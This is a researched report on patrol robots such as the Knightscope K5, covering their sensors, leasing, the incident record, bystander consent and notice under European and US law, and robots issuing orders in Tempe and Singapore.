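# Security and Patrol Robots in Public Spaces: Bystanders, Oversight and Accountability

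## What patrol robots are and who stands behind them

A patrol robot is a mobile machine that follows a route largely by itself, records its surroundings and reports to humans for security purposes. The robots film, play announcements and alert people elsewhere. Since about 2015, the owners of malls, parks, airports, stations and car parks, along with a few police departments, have used them, usually on lease and often for only a few months. Most people who meet these robots are bystanders who neither bought nor hired them and whom nobody asked whether they wanted to deal with them.

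The best documented model is the K5, made by Knightscope, a Californian company that William Santana Li and Stacy Stephens launched in 2013. Donaldson's *Knightscope K5 robot*, a trade-magazine profile from the turn of 2025, lists the Sandy Hook school shooting and the Boston Marathon bombing among the founders' motives. In November 2014, only four K5s were about to enter service, according to Engadget's *Autonomous, human-sized security robots are almost here* (2014). Reporters at the nonprofit outlet Proof News later counted American deployments for 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* and found that Knightscope was behind more of them than any other maker, which makes the K5 the natural standard example.

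### The K5

Knightscope lists its current model as 164 centimetres tall, 89 wide and 113 long. It weighs 190 kilograms (420 pounds) and moves at up to 4.8 kilometres an hour, a walking pace. Four high-definition cameras near the top of its egg-shaped body provide a 360-degree view. They are roughly at eye level, which, as Donaldson notes, makes it easier to capture faces. An infrared camera detects heat from a fire, a recently driven car or a person hiding in shadow. The robot also has four microphones, a loudspeaker, four strobe lights and a call button that dials a telephone number the client chooses.

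Older K5s differ from the current model in weight and sensors, which matters when reading about a particular incident. Durham's *New "K"night Watchman* (2016) put the weight at 300 pounds, and Knightscope's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator for 2021, put it at 398. The robot that collided with a toddler in a Palo Alto mall in July 2016 was therefore probably some 50 kilograms lighter than the one on sale now. Robotics 24/7's *NYPD to Use Knightscope Security Robot to Help Police City* listed 16 microphones, five lidar units (which measure distance with laser light) and seven sonar units for the 2023 model. The current model has four microphones, six lidar units and 13 sonar units.

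The K5 does more than film. It reads licence plates, and by 2021 it could also flag any vehicle that had stood in one spot for more than 24 hours. It can detect people and alert the client when someone appears on the premises. In January 2021 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quoted Knightscope's account of how the robot also detects wireless devices. According to that account, it records any device emitting a Wi-Fi signal within nearly 500 feet (about 150 metres), along with the time, the distance, how long the device stayed and how often it had been there recently. Knightscope's annual report for 2021 described signal detection more modestly, as a way to find rogue routers near a data centre or similar site. If the first description is accurate, the robot can record the devices of bystanders who never come within sight of it.

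It is harder to establish whether the K5 uses face recognition. The police of Huntington Park, a small city near Los Angeles, told their council in 2019 that the K5 could check faces, plates and smartphones against a "blacklist", according to documents obtained for MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. New York's police said in 2023 that their K5 did not use face recognition. Knightscope's current catalogue, *The Autonomous Security Force*, lists the function for a stationary device but not for the K5. What a K5 records and compares thus depends on its year and the client's settings, and people cannot tell either by looking at the robot.

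The K5 needs smooth ground of the kind that suits a wheelchair. It can manage ramps with a gradient of up to 20 per cent and go around speed bumps, but it cannot climb stairs, as Popular Science reported in *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot—for now*. It also cannot hold a door, pull two people apart or detain anyone, and it can act on a person only through sound, light and its own bulk. Li told Donaldson that arming the robots was a "bright red line" he would not cross.

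The robot must also return regularly to its charging dock. Knightscope's brochure lists two and a half to three hours of patrol per charge and 20 to 30 minutes to recharge, but the company's *How the K5 Robot Patrols Without Human Help* lists one to one and a half hours and a recharge of about 30 minutes. Depending on which figures hold at a site, the robot spends between two thirds and nine tenths of its time moving. It continues recording at the dock, which the company prefers to place where a guard would otherwise stand.

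### What it does alone and what people do

Driving is the most automatic part of the K5's operation. Lidar, sonar, motion sensors and wheel counters feed software that maps the site and locates the robot on the map at the same time. When someone steps in front, the K5 can stop, play a phrase such as "Excuse me" and steer around them. It also finds its dock unaided. Donaldson equates this with "Level 5 autonomy", a term from self-driving cars, but that is too generous, because Level 5 means driving wherever a human could and the K5 keeps to a mapped and fenced-in area. To set this up, Knightscope's staff survey the site, program the routes from the client's map and spend several days on installation and debugging. The client can later change times and zones in a web browser.

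Detection is automatic in a narrower sense, since the functions Knightscope describes are fairly simple tests of whether a person is present at a certain hour, a plate matches a list or a surface is too hot. The Huntington Park police told their council that the machine could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal", but none of the functions Knightscope lists would do that. Someone has to decide beforehand what counts as suspicious, as EFF objected, and a rule that picks out people who move quickly will also pick out joggers. Until recently, the robot raised an alert and a human judged it. Knightscope now sells software that it says settles 90 per cent of events before a human sees them, but the company gives no figure for how many of those the software settles wrongly.

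A patrol robot's loudspeaker can play a recorded message, read out text that a supervisor types, or carry a live human voice. Someone the robot addresses may not be able to tell which they are hearing, and so may not know whether anyone will hear their reply.

Patrol robots have sometimes needed a human escort even when they drive themselves. When the New York Police Department (NYPD) tried out a K5 robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023, an officer regularly walked beside it, partly to protect it from vandals, Popular Science reported.

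The robot dogs that police use differ from the K5, although news stories often present them together. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Government & Public Safety Kit* (2023) describes a four-legged machine that weighs about 50 kilograms, roughly a quarter of the K5's weight, and moves at up to 5.8 kilometres an hour. It climbs steps up to 30 centimetres high, so it can reach places the K5 cannot. In New York, a human steers it. NYPD's *Situational Awareness Cameras* (2023), in which the department must publicly describe this technology and its limits, distinguishes cameras on remote-controlled robots from cameras on robots that travel pre-programmed routes. The New York City Department of Investigation, in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD (OIG-NYPD) Issues Report* (2024), made the same distinction between the "remotely-operated" dog, nicknamed Digidog, and the autonomous K5.

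The NYPD's rules for the two robots differ. Only the Chief of Department, its highest-ranking uniformed officer, may authorise Digidog, and only for emergencies, and the department stores none of its video. The K5 was used for routine deterrence, and the department kept its video for 30 days. Someone must decide each time whether to send in Digidog, while a patrol robot follows its schedule once someone has decided to deploy it. A robot dog that walked a set route by itself would also be a patrol robot, so having legs does not determine which kind a machine is.

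### The parties and the lease

Knightscope, which makes the K5, usually keeps ownership of the robot. Stephens told Donaldson that "we own the asset" so that staff can collect an old robot and leave a new one in its place. Knightscope's *Form 10-Q* (2026) lists the robots among the company's assets, at about $8 million at the end of March 2026. Customers pay for a subscription that covers the machine, its dock, repairs, data transfer, software updates and access to the browser interface. Knightscope employees also monitor the condition of every robot around the clock, from battery charge to temperature.

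The client is the site owner, city or police department that uses the robot. It chooses the area and hours, receives the alerts, and decides who gets the call when someone presses the call button. The remote monitor, a person elsewhere who sees the alerts and can speak through the robot or send for help, may or may not work for the client. Where police are the client, emergency dispatchers or assigned officers can follow the feed. An apartment complex without a control room can pay Knightscope's own analysts to act as the remote monitor. Other clients rely on their own security staff.

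Large security companies have resold Knightscope's robots as part of their own services, which adds another contract between the maker and the site. In 2026 Knightscope bought a guard company, Event Risk, and began to offer robots, remote analysts and human guards in a single contract. Li told 404 Media that technology "cannot do everything — and neither can people". Police are either the client, as in Huntington Park and New York, or the force someone calls when a situation exceeds the powers of guards and analysts. Bystanders have no contract with any of these parties.

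Patrol robots are priced by the hour or by the month, and the unit affects what people compare them to. New York's mayor at the time, Eric Adams, compared the K5 to a worker, saying that its $9 an hour was below the minimum wage and that it took no meal breaks. The invoices look more like those for leased office equipment. MuckRock found that Huntington Park paid $8,000 a month in 2019, less a prorated credit of $1,066 for four days in June when the robot was out of service. Li later put the range at $650 to $5,500 a month, and San Antonio's airport received an offer of $21,000 for a year. New York bought its two robot dogs outright for $750,000, StateScoop reported.

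Leasing makes it easy for a client to try a robot and to give it back. San Antonio's airport declined a year's lease after a one-month test, while Huntington Park signed up for a sixth year in August 2024. Leasing also divides knowledge and control between the client, which knows the site and the people in it, and the maker, which knows the software and can change it remotely. The maker's technicians may also see what the robot has recorded. The NYPD, for example, allowed vendors access to the K5's data when maintenance required it. The credit in Huntington Park's contract was based on days in working order, so the city would have paid the full rate for a day on which the robot ran smoothly but nobody answered its call button.

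### Where they patrol

The type of place determines who sets the rules and how easily people can stay away. Streets and sidewalks are public, and a private client has no special authority over them. In 2017, for example, San Francisco ordered an animal shelter to stop running a Knightscope robot along the sidewalks outside its office. A park is also public, but the city that runs it can itself be the client. Stations and airports usually have public owners too, but people pass through them because they have to, and parts of an airport are closed to anyone without a badge.

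A privately owned public space, such as a mall, a plaza or a mixed-use campus, is open to everyone, but its owner sets the rules. (City planners often use the phrase more narrowly, for plazas that a developer must keep open in exchange for permission to build more.) The owner can bring in a robot much as it would hire a guard, and can ask a visitor to leave. Car parks can be privately or publicly owned. The garage in Salem, Oregon, where three robots from the Oregon company Daxbot patrolled in 2026, for example, was a city project.

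The American cases in the table come from 404 Media, MuckRock and the *Knightscope* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near-harms involving AI. Other companies make the Asian robots, since Knightscope sells only in the United States, according to its *10K 2023FY*.

| Where | Kind of place | When | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto, California | Mall | 2016 | K5 |
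| San Francisco | Sidewalk | 2017 | Knightscope robot, for an animal shelter |
| Huntington Park, California | City park | From 2019 | K5, for the police |
| New York | Subway station | 2023–2024 | K5, for the police |
| San Antonio, Texas | Airport | 2024 | Knightscope robot, one-month test |
| Dublin, Ohio | City park | 2025–2026 | Knightscope robot, for the city |
| Salem, Oregon | Parking garage | 2026 | Three Daxbots, for the city |
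| Two World Cup stadiums | Stadium | 2026 | Boston Dynamics robot dogs |
| China | Airports, later city streets | From 2016; streets 2025–2026 | Wheeled robots, later also humanoids |
| Singapore | Town centre | 2021 | Wheeled robots, for public agencies |
| South Korea | Parks | 2020s | Wheeled robots |

In the World Cup case, 404 Media names neither stadium and does not report whether the dogs walked autonomously or under a human's control.

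The number of patrol robots is hard to establish. EFF put Knightscope's fleet at around 100 in February 2020. In 2023 the company reported 30 clients in ten states, according to Gothamist's *Robot dogs, tiny rocket ships will soon work alongside NYPD officers*. Donaldson's profile gives a figure of more than 10,000 machines, and the company's 2026 advertising gives 434 clients. These much larger numbers cover Knightscope's whole business, which has included roadside and campus emergency phones since 2022.

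### What the record consists of

Almost everything known about these deployments comes from press reports, public-records requests, incident databases and the companies themselves. Each source has its own gaps, and these gaps overlap.

Press coverage is the broadest source. By combing through articles and contacting contract holders, the Proof News reporters found at least 21 American deployments since 2015, more than half of which have ended. That total covers all makers and all years, yet it is smaller than the 30 clients that Knightscope alone claimed in 2023. If the company's figure was right, a large share of the sites is missing from the public record, most likely private ones that never made the news. Many contract holders did not answer the reporters, including the Palo Alto mall and a mixed-use campus in Tempe, Arizona, and Li declined to discuss the programmes that had ended. Reporters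 also make mistakes. 404 Media describes Knightscope as $273 million in debt, but the company's filing for March 2026 shows total liabilities of $25.6 million. The larger number resembles the capital that shareholders have paid in.

Records requests produce better documents, such as the invoices and the staff report from Huntington Park, but they work only on public bodies, and a mall has no duty to reply. Even for police robots, information was so incomplete in 2019 that MuckRock's *Is the new officer policing your local beat actually a robot?* asked readers to report sightings.

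Company statements are not equally reliable. A company can face legal penalties for false statements in its securities filings, and Knightscope discloses its losses and doubts about its survival there. Its marketing is not held to the same standard, as the two battery figures suggest.

The incident database lists four events under Knightscope, all from 2016 to 2019: the collision with the toddler, a K5 that ended up in a Washington fountain, the animal shelter's patrols, and a woman in Huntington Park who pressed the call button during a fight and got no response. The fountain incident, in which nobody was harmed, has 29 reports attached to it, and the toddler collision has 27. The unanswered call for help has only five, though it was arguably the most serious failure of a robot to do its security job. Attention seems to have depended more on how striking the image was than on how serious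 the incident was.

Knightscope claims more than 4.4 million hours of autonomous operation. Four incidents in that time are weak evidence that the robots are very safe, because an incident enters the record only if someone notices that something went wrong, connects it with the robot and tells a journalist, preferably with a video. If a guard questions someone after a false alert, that person may never learn that a machine prompted it. Passers-by can't see when a robot fails to send an alert. The maker and the client may hold logs of such events, but the raw video included in the subscription is kept for only 30 days. At San Antonio's airport, for example, a robot did not respond efficiently when door alarms sounded. Nobody was injured and no video went viral, and the failure became public because a spokesperson answered a reporter's question.

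## Notice and consent when a robot records passers-by

People who walk past a patrol robot without complaint have not necessarily agreed to it. They may stay silent because they have not noticed the cameras, do not know whom to complain to or are in a hurry. Whether they consented depends on what they knew and how difficult it would have been to refuse.

### Consent, notice and toleration

Consent is informed and voluntary agreement that a person could have refused without giving up too much. Notice means telling people that a system is present, what it does and who runs it, whether or not they agree to it. Toleration means only that a person puts up with the robot, for whatever reason, and they may know nothing about it.

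The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national privacy authorities. Under its *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020), walking through a gate or hallway into an area marked as monitored does not normally count as consent, because it is neither a statement nor a clear act of agreement. The guidelines cover video cameras in general. Inferring consent is even harder to justify with a robot, since it may roll up to someone who was already sitting on a bench.

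Bystanders often make some effort to tolerate a robot. *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (2026), a study of robotic benches, describes earlier ethnographic work by Pelikan and colleagues in which bystanders stepped aside, changed their pace or briefly gave way to robots in the street. This made the robots look like an ordinary part of the street, and anyone who counted only complaints would have recorded it as acceptance. *Beyond the User* (Dobrosovestnova, Babel and Pelikan, 2025) distinguishes people who encounter a robot as part of a service, as something moving along the same street, or as a matter of public debate. People can therefore object somewhere other than the street, and someone who makes way for a K5 may later write to the council about it.

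A shopper who can go elsewhere comes closest to consenting. Suppose a sign at the mall entrance explains what the robot records and who keeps the data, and a similar mall without a robot is ten minutes away. If she reads the sign and goes in, she has accepted some recording, because she could easily have refused, even if European law would require a clearer act of consent. But a robot in the car park may have read her licence plate before she reached the sign. If the description of wireless detection that EFF quoted in 2021 is accurate, the robot may also have detected her phone from 150 metres away.

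A commuter whose station has only one entrance cannot refuse to be recorded without giving up her journey, however good the sign is. The European Data Protection Board accepts approval given on entry only where the operator can restrict access and the public has no right to enter anyway, which rules out most stations.

Notice that a robot is recording may not reach a blind passer-by. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (Bhat and Zhao, 2022) reports interviews with 17 legally blind people, 13 of whom had little or no vision. Recruitment favoured people who had experience with several kinds of robot. The interviews covered vacuum robots, delivery robots and drones, so they offer only indirect evidence about patrol robots. One man on a San Francisco sidewalk heard something between traffic noises, and then his cane touched a moving box. He worked out that it was probably a delivery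 robot, but the encounter made him anxious. Another participant found it distressing that "somebody else is watching you when you can't be watching them".

All 17 wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. The K5 in Huntington Park hummed a tune and asked visitors to keep the park clean, according to NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019). A blind visitor who heard this would know that something was coming, but not that it was filming. A spoken announcement could disclose the filming, but people would probably hear it only once they were already on camera.

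### The argument that no consent is needed

A supporter of patrol robots can accept all of this and reply that nobody needed the passers-by's consent in the first place. The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone may lawfully look at people in a public place.
2. A patrol robot sees what a guard or a fixed camera sees.
3. So a patrol robot needs no more permission than a guard or a fixed camera does.

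There are good arguments for letting robots record passers-by without their consent. In *Katz v. United States* (1967), the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional protection against searches does not cover what a person knowingly exposes to the public. Requiring consent would also let any passer-by, including a car thief, veto a measure meant to protect everyone else. And a robot about as tall as a person is harder to overlook than a small ceiling camera, so it arguably gives better notice than the cameras already in use.

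Even researchers, who normally need consent, make exceptions in public places. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Bremers and colleagues (2024) describe running two robotic trash barrels in plazas in Manhattan and Brooklyn for a total of 20 hours in the summers of 2022 and 2023. Hidden operators steered the barrels, which visitors assumed were driving themselves. The team avoided posters because they might have attracted some people and put off others. Afterwards, it asked people who had engaged with the robots for their consent, including permission to use footage of them, and recorded their spoken answers. It did not ask passers-by who were only incidentally involved. The business improvement district, the local body that manages the site, gave written permission.

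This is a weaker precedent for patrol robots than it seems. The team could adjust the usual consent procedure because the research posed minimal risk, whereas a security robot records people partly so that someone can identify them later. The district allowed the barrels in the plaza, but that did not mean visitors had agreed to meet them. Bu and colleagues also warn that people who dislike a robot may quietly avoid it, so interviewing only those who engage with it will give too favourable a picture.

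Premise 2 is the weak point because it treats a guard and a fixed camera as interchangeable. A guard moves around but soon forgets most of the people he sees. A fixed camera stores its video, but people who know where it is can take another route. The K5 both moves around and stores its video, normally for 30 days. A guard wearing a body camera would be a closer comparison. The K5's eye-level cameras also capture more of a face under a cap or hood than a ceiling camera would.

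A guard can note down a few licence plates, but the K5 can read 1,200 a minute, and JOLT Digest's *Under the Watchful, Unblinking Eye* warns that plate readings can add up to a permanent record of where someone drives. Fixed plate readers can do this too, but they are themselves controversial, so the robot's resemblance to them is a weak defence. LAist, reporting on readers installed in a Los Angeles park in late 2024, noted that federal immigration authorities can get data from the same company's readers by asking local police.

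Premise 1 also fails for phones. Being visible in public exposes a person's face and number plate to a guard, but not the address their phone uses to identify itself to a network. According to a Huntington Park document quoted by FindLaw, the K5 could identify smartphones "down to the MAC and IP addresses". A MAC address identifies a device on a local network. Many newer phones broadcast temporary addresses, which makes them harder to recognise on a second visit, but a guard still could not see those addresses.

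Shops have long kept photographs of people they have banned, which guards can compare with the faces they see. A machine that does this by face recognition has to measure the face of everyone who passes to find the few on its list. In an example from the EDPB, a hotel that uses face recognition to greet VIPs who have agreed to it also needs the consent of every other guest whose face it scans. A blacklist raises the same problem, except that the people on it have not consented either.

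Leaving face recognition off the robot does not fully solve the problem of notice and consent. New York's police said that their K5 did not use it, but privacy advocate Albert Fox Cahn said in a statement quoted by JOLT Digest that no binding policy stopped them from running face recognition on the robot's images later. A notice that was accurate at the time of filming could therefore become misleading.

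The argument works for a robot that only shows live video to a guard and stores nothing, but not for one that collects phone identifiers or checks everyone against a list. A client using the second kind of robot needs a further justification. This need not be the consent of every passer-by, since the objection about vetoes still applies.

### What Huntington Park's visitors were not told

Huntington Park's police recommended the K5 robot to the city council as an improvement on the city's fixed surveillance system, according to records MuckRock obtained. The file names in MuckRock's *Huntington Park Police Department* indicate that the council approved the agreement in November 2018 and that it took effect in January 2019. The robot began patrolling Salt Lake Park that June.

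Quartz quotes the maker calling the blacklist a "'black' or 'unwanted' list". The company would send an alert when the K5 detected a match. The police also released their general policy on video surveillance, but MuckRock found nothing in the records on the criteria for putting a face, plate or phone on the list. Without criteria, a person on the list would have had little basis for disputing their inclusion.

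These documents show what Knightscope offered and what the police told the council, but not that anyone ever used a blacklist. When NBC News visited the park later in 2019, only Knightscope had access to the live video, and the police were still working on getting it sent to officers' phones. The police chief, Cosme Lozano, said his department had needed to ask the company for footage only when someone vandalised the robot. An unused blacklist would be less intrusive, but visitors could not have known whether one was in use.

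After months of patrols, the park still had no sign explaining what the robot did or why it was there. Lozano told NBC News that the department did not want to advertise the robot falsely and would post the information once its features were properly connected. This was a reasonable concern about the emergency button, which did not yet reach the police, but a poor reason not to mention the working cameras. Early in the deployment, officers had used the robot's footage to track down people who had tipped it over. The department could have posted a short sign stating that the robot filmed visitors, that Knightscope received the video and that anyone in danger should call 911.

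Most of the people who spoke to NBC News about the park's robot were fond of it, and a snack-bar worker felt safer walking to his car after his shift. But all of them admitted that they did not know everything it could do. One mother wondered whether she would get into trouble for touching it, who was guiding it and whether she should still call 911. Her family apparently liked the robot, but she did not know enough about it to consent to being recorded.

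### Deterrence through uncertainty

The missing sign may have suited Knightscope. Stephens confirmed to NBC News that the public's ignorance of what the robot can do is integral to its role as a deterrent. People might have "any kind of grand thought" about its abilities, he said, and decide to go somewhere else rather than risk it. This is plausible, since a thief who believes the robot can recognise him has the same reason to leave whether or not it can, and dummy cameras rely on the same effect.

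People other than thieves also overestimate the robot. Someone under attack may expect help from it, and a parent may watch a child less closely. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, warned NBC News of this false sense of security. He agreed that uncertainty was central to the robot's value as a security tool, but said the city was obliged to educate the public about it. He also thought people who understood the stakes would behave more predictably, which could help the police reduce crime. Stephens himself disliked the name "HP RoboCop" because it suggested a machine that shoots people and intervenes in crimes.

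Honest notice is compatible with part of this strategy, because a client can tell everyone what the robot records without revealing when it will pass. The client does not have to publish the robot's timetable, exact position or alert thresholds, just as a shop does not have to announce when its guards take breaks. The EDPB likewise does not require a sign to show where a camera is, provided that people can tell which area it covers.

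A client cannot honestly leave people guessing about whether the robot identifies them, who is watching or whether it can summon help. For Stephens, silence is useful because people imagine that the robot does more. The European rule on recording has the opposite effect. If a sign does not mention storing footage or transferring it to others, the EDPB holds that people should be able to trust that there is only live monitoring.

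Nobody appears to have compared the same patrol robot with and without an explanatory sign, so it is unknown how much deterrence a client would lose by posting one. Lozano said crime had fallen in the robot's patrol area, but he had no such comparison.

### What bystanders want to know

*Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports the most relevant interviews. The researchers spoke remotely with 17 people in the United States in the summer and autumn of 2020 and showed them pictures of a K5 edited into an airport, a mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. The recruitment messages mentioned robots in public places but not security, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on policing. Nine participants were men, seven women and one non-binary. None was Black or over 64, and none had knowingly met a security robot.

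Participants' acceptance of the robots depended heavily on the place and the purpose. They were fairly comfortable with robots where they already expected security, such as airports, and less so in residential streets. One participant thought a robot at a playground might protect children during the day but suspected that at night it would be there to watch homeless people. Face recognition was the main exception to their tolerance of surveillance. Marcu and colleagues write that participants found it more acceptable to detect certain behaviour than to track particular individuals, which is what a system that matches faces against a blacklist does.

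Participants were also uneasy because they could not tell whether the robot made its own decisions, followed a script or had a human operator. They worried about errors if the robot was in control and about the operator's agenda if a person was. Some preferred government control because the government answers to citizens, while others did not trust the police or immigration officers with such a machine. Passers-by could not learn who operates the robot or how it is controlled from a sign with only the words "security robot".

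Several women said they would feel safer with a robot than with a human guard, and one explained that a machine has no bad intentions. Another said she cared more about her physical safety than about who held information on her. These are good reasons for some people to welcome a robot, but they are not consent from everyone else who uses the car park. The sample is too small to show how common such views are, and the interviews took place during large protests against police violence, which influenced many answers. Marcu and colleagues caution that meeting a real robot might have changed participants' minds.

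In a newer study, *Robots in the City*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how a robot affects how safe a street looks. They made 18 images from three Seoul street scenes, by day and by night, with no robot, a delivery robot or a humanoid. They told respondents that the humanoid patrolled for security and helped pedestrians. Twenty-five people saw two versions of the same scene and picked the one that looked safer. Two AI models did the same, each answering as 500 invented people of different ages, incomes and regions.

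| Human respondents who judged the robot image safer than the empty street | Day | Night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 51% | 68% | 59% |
| Humanoid | 19% | 37% | 28% |

Respondents usually thought the street looked safer without the humanoid, even though it was the robot with the security job. Both robots did better at night. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 25 respondents, and none of them saw a K5 or a moving robot.

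The AI models' answers are weak evidence about people. When Jang and colleagues matched the invented people to the real respondents by age and gender, one model's preference for the humanoid over the empty street rose from 8 per cent by day to 65 per cent at night, a much larger rise than among humans. The researchers treat the models' answers as simulated judgements. They also did not ask about recording, and a person can feel safer near a robot while objecting to what it stores.

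Video can show what people do when a robot approaches them, which pictures cannot. *Walking with Robots* (Brown, Pelikan and Broth, 2026) analysed video of cleaning robots in transit spaces. Similar work on patrol robots could show how often people step aside or take another route, and so how much effort they spend tolerating the robots.

### What the law requires instead of consent

European law largely accepts that a camera operator cannot collect consent from a crowd. EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) treats consent as an exceptional basis for video surveillance, because every person on camera would have to give it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, the operator needs some other lawful basis. For a private client, this is usually a "legitimate interest", which has to pass three tests:

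- The interest must be real and current. A shop can point to vandalism in its neighbourhood, but national crime statistics are not enough.
- The surveillance must be necessary. The client has to consider less intrusive measures first, such as better lighting, stronger locks or human guards.
- The interests and rights of the people on camera must not outweigh the client's interest.

The second test bears on the claim that a robot is no different from a guard, because the EDPB's guidelines include guards among the alternatives a client should consider before it installs cameras. The third test depends on the place. The guidelines approve of monitoring a car park with repeated thefts during the hours when the thefts happen. In parks and other places where people relax, people can expect to be free of monitoring, and their interests will often prevail. A sign does not change this, because announcing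 surveillance does not make it reasonable to expect. On this reasoning, a private client would find it much easier to justify a K5 in a car park than in a park. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks and need a basis in law. Police fighting crime come under a separate directive.

Notice is compulsory whatever the legal basis for recording, and it has two layers. The first is a sign at about eye level, placed where people see it before they enter the monitored area. It should give the purpose of the recording, the operator's identity, people's rights and anything that might surprise them. "For your safety" is too vague a purpose. The sign must also direct people to the second layer, a fuller explanation that should be available without a phone, for example at an information desk. The EDPB considers that storing video for a few days is often enough, since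 people generally notice damage within a day or two. A client that kept a robot's video for 30 days would have to explain why it needed so long.

People recorded on camera also have the right to ask for a copy of the footage, though the operator may have to blur other people before handing it over. The EDPB expects someone requesting footage from a mall with 30,000 visitors a day to give the time of their visit to within about an hour. People can also object to the recording before, during or after a visit, and the operator must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. To use these rights when a robot is recording, a bystander would need to know whom to contact, and the contact would need the authority to act on the request.

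These rules assume fixed cameras. The nearest ruling on moving cameras concerns ticket inspectors in Stockholm, whose body cameras recorded images and sound continuously and overwrote them after a short time unless someone saved them (Pingen, 2026, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*). Sweden's privacy authority had fined the transport company, partly for telling passengers too little. The company argued that it had collected the data indirectly, which would have changed what it had to tell passengers and when. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the company collected the data directly from passengers and had to inform them immediately, according to the court's press release *GDPR* (2025). The company could put the most important points on a warning sign and the rest somewhere easily accessible. The same reasoning should apply to a robot that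 films passers-by. Anyone close enough to read a sign on the robot is already on camera, so its client would probably need signs at the entrances to the patrol area as well as on the machine.

The United States has no general federal equivalent of these rules. The constitutional limit on searches applies to the government but not to a private mall, and the *Katz* principle leaves police considerable freedom to film in public. The Supreme Court qualified that principle in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which held that police generally need a warrant to obtain long-term records of a phone's location from a telephone company. The ruling suggests that many individually harmless observations can together amount to a search, but the court said it was not questioning the use of conventional security cameras. It has not decided whether using a robot to log phones and license plates counts as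 a search.

State and local rules fill some of the gaps. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect scans of people's faces, and California lets residents ask larger companies what data they hold and have it deleted. New York City requires its police to publish a policy on each surveillance technology, but this doesn't give passers-by the right to refuse. MassRobotics' *Public-Facing Robots in Shared Spaces*, a summary of a September 2025 workshop in Boston with participants from government and industry, reports that most existing regulations treat robots as products, vehicles or pilot projects. It concludes that none of these categories accounts for machines that operate among "non-consenting members of the public".

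## What authority a robot has to give orders or move people on

Passers-by can ignore a robot that only films them, but when a robot tells them to leave, they have to guess what will happen if they stay, usually from only its looks and voice. The outcome depends on legal power, apparent authority and enforcement, and a robot can have one of these without the others.

The law gives people and organisations the power to make others comply, so a robot can only pass on an order from someone who has that power. For example, the owner of a mall or campus can withdraw a visitor's permission to be there, and a visitor who stays is then trespassing. Police officers can give certain orders and arrest people.

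Apparent authority is the power a robot seems to have because of its looks, labels or speech. Lawyers also use the term more narrowly, for the authority of an agent whose employer has led others to believe the agent may act for it. Enforcement is the ability to make people obey an order. To enforce an order, a K5 relies on a guard or police officer coming.

If a landlord painted a robot dark blue, put a badge on it and had it say "Move along" to people on the sidewalk, many would probably go, although the landlord has no power there and nobody is coming to enforce the order. A police label can mislead people even when the police are the client. The emergency button on Huntington Park's "HP RoboCop" did not at first reach the police.

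A robot needs little to make its role convincing. In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a locked student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone did so. When the robot posed as a courier for a fictional food-delivery company, 16 of 21 people let it in, although only its appearance supported the role. The disguise also gave people a reason to open the door, however, and the robot was asking for help rather than giving orders.

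### Orders in Tempe and Singapore

Robots at the IDEA Tempe Campus in Arizona seemed to have very little authority, but their orders had legal power behind them. Phoenix New Times' *Uncanny Valley* describes an evening when two Daxbots, about 90 centimetres tall with cartoon eyes, told three young men that they were trespassing. The men had ridden in on motorised skateboards and looked ready to kick the robots' heads. Adam Pioth, a local resident who was fond of the robots, talked them out of it.

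The Boyer Company, a property developer, owned the campus and could decide who could stay. Transcend Security Solutions, a guard firm, had brought in the robots in January 2025, according to Phoenix New Times. Transcend's staff could watch live video and respond, while Daxbot's operators in Oregon took over when a robot faced a harder decision. The article does not mention which rule the men had broken, such as a closing time or a ban on wheels. Boyer could have waived either, and a guard could probably have done so on its behalf, but it is less clear whether an operator in Oregon could have.

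Under Arizona law, people trespass if they knowingly stay after a reasonable request to leave from someone who controls the property, or despite reasonable notice that they may not be there. A robot's loudspeaker could plausibly deliver such a request, much as a sign can give notice. But a visitor who has just seen the robot's eyes turn into hearts may not realise the warning is serious. If the software misread the scene, the warning may not reflect anyone's decision.

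That evening, two police officers enforced the owner's wishes. Someone had accused Pioth of trespassing and damaging the robots, so the officers questioned him as he walked away and told him not to return. He denied doing any damage, though he had blown smoke at one robot and put a sticker on it. He could argue with the officers, but the article describes no way to appeal to Boyer, which could have lifted the ban. Pioth planned to keep filming from a nearby public path, where the owner had no right to exclude him.

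One of his videos, in which he outwitted a robot that told him to "leave the premises", appeared on *America's Funniest Home Videos*. He later told 404 Media that the robots no longer shouted at him and would just pause, look and slowly move on. By March 2026 they were gone. Nobody has explained the change, but regular visitors may well learn to ignore a robot if disobeying it has no consequences.

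Singapore's Xavier robots had the state behind them. In September 2021, HTX, a government technology agency for public safety, began a three-week trial in Toa Payoh Central, a busy town centre. HTX (2021) listed five "undesirable social behaviours" that the robots would look for:

- smoking where it was prohibited
- illegal hawking
- improperly parked bicycles in a public housing agency's mall
- gatherings of more than five people, which Covid rules then banned
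- motorcycles and motorised devices on footpaths

Public agencies for the environment, food, transport and housing took part in the trial, and each had an interest in enforcing some of these rules. Officials mainly wanted to save labour, since looking for illegal hawkers across the island takes many officers. *Robots monitor for ‘undesirable behaviour’ in Singapore* (Wray, 2021) also reported warnings about civil liberties and about digital surveillance becoming normal.

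When a Xavier robot detected one of its five target behaviours, it alerted a control centre and displayed a message to the public. Officers could speak through an intercom, play a recorded message or send someone. They could presumably waive the rule by doing nothing further, but people nearby might already have read the message. Camera images of six people at a lift may also not show that they are two separate groups.

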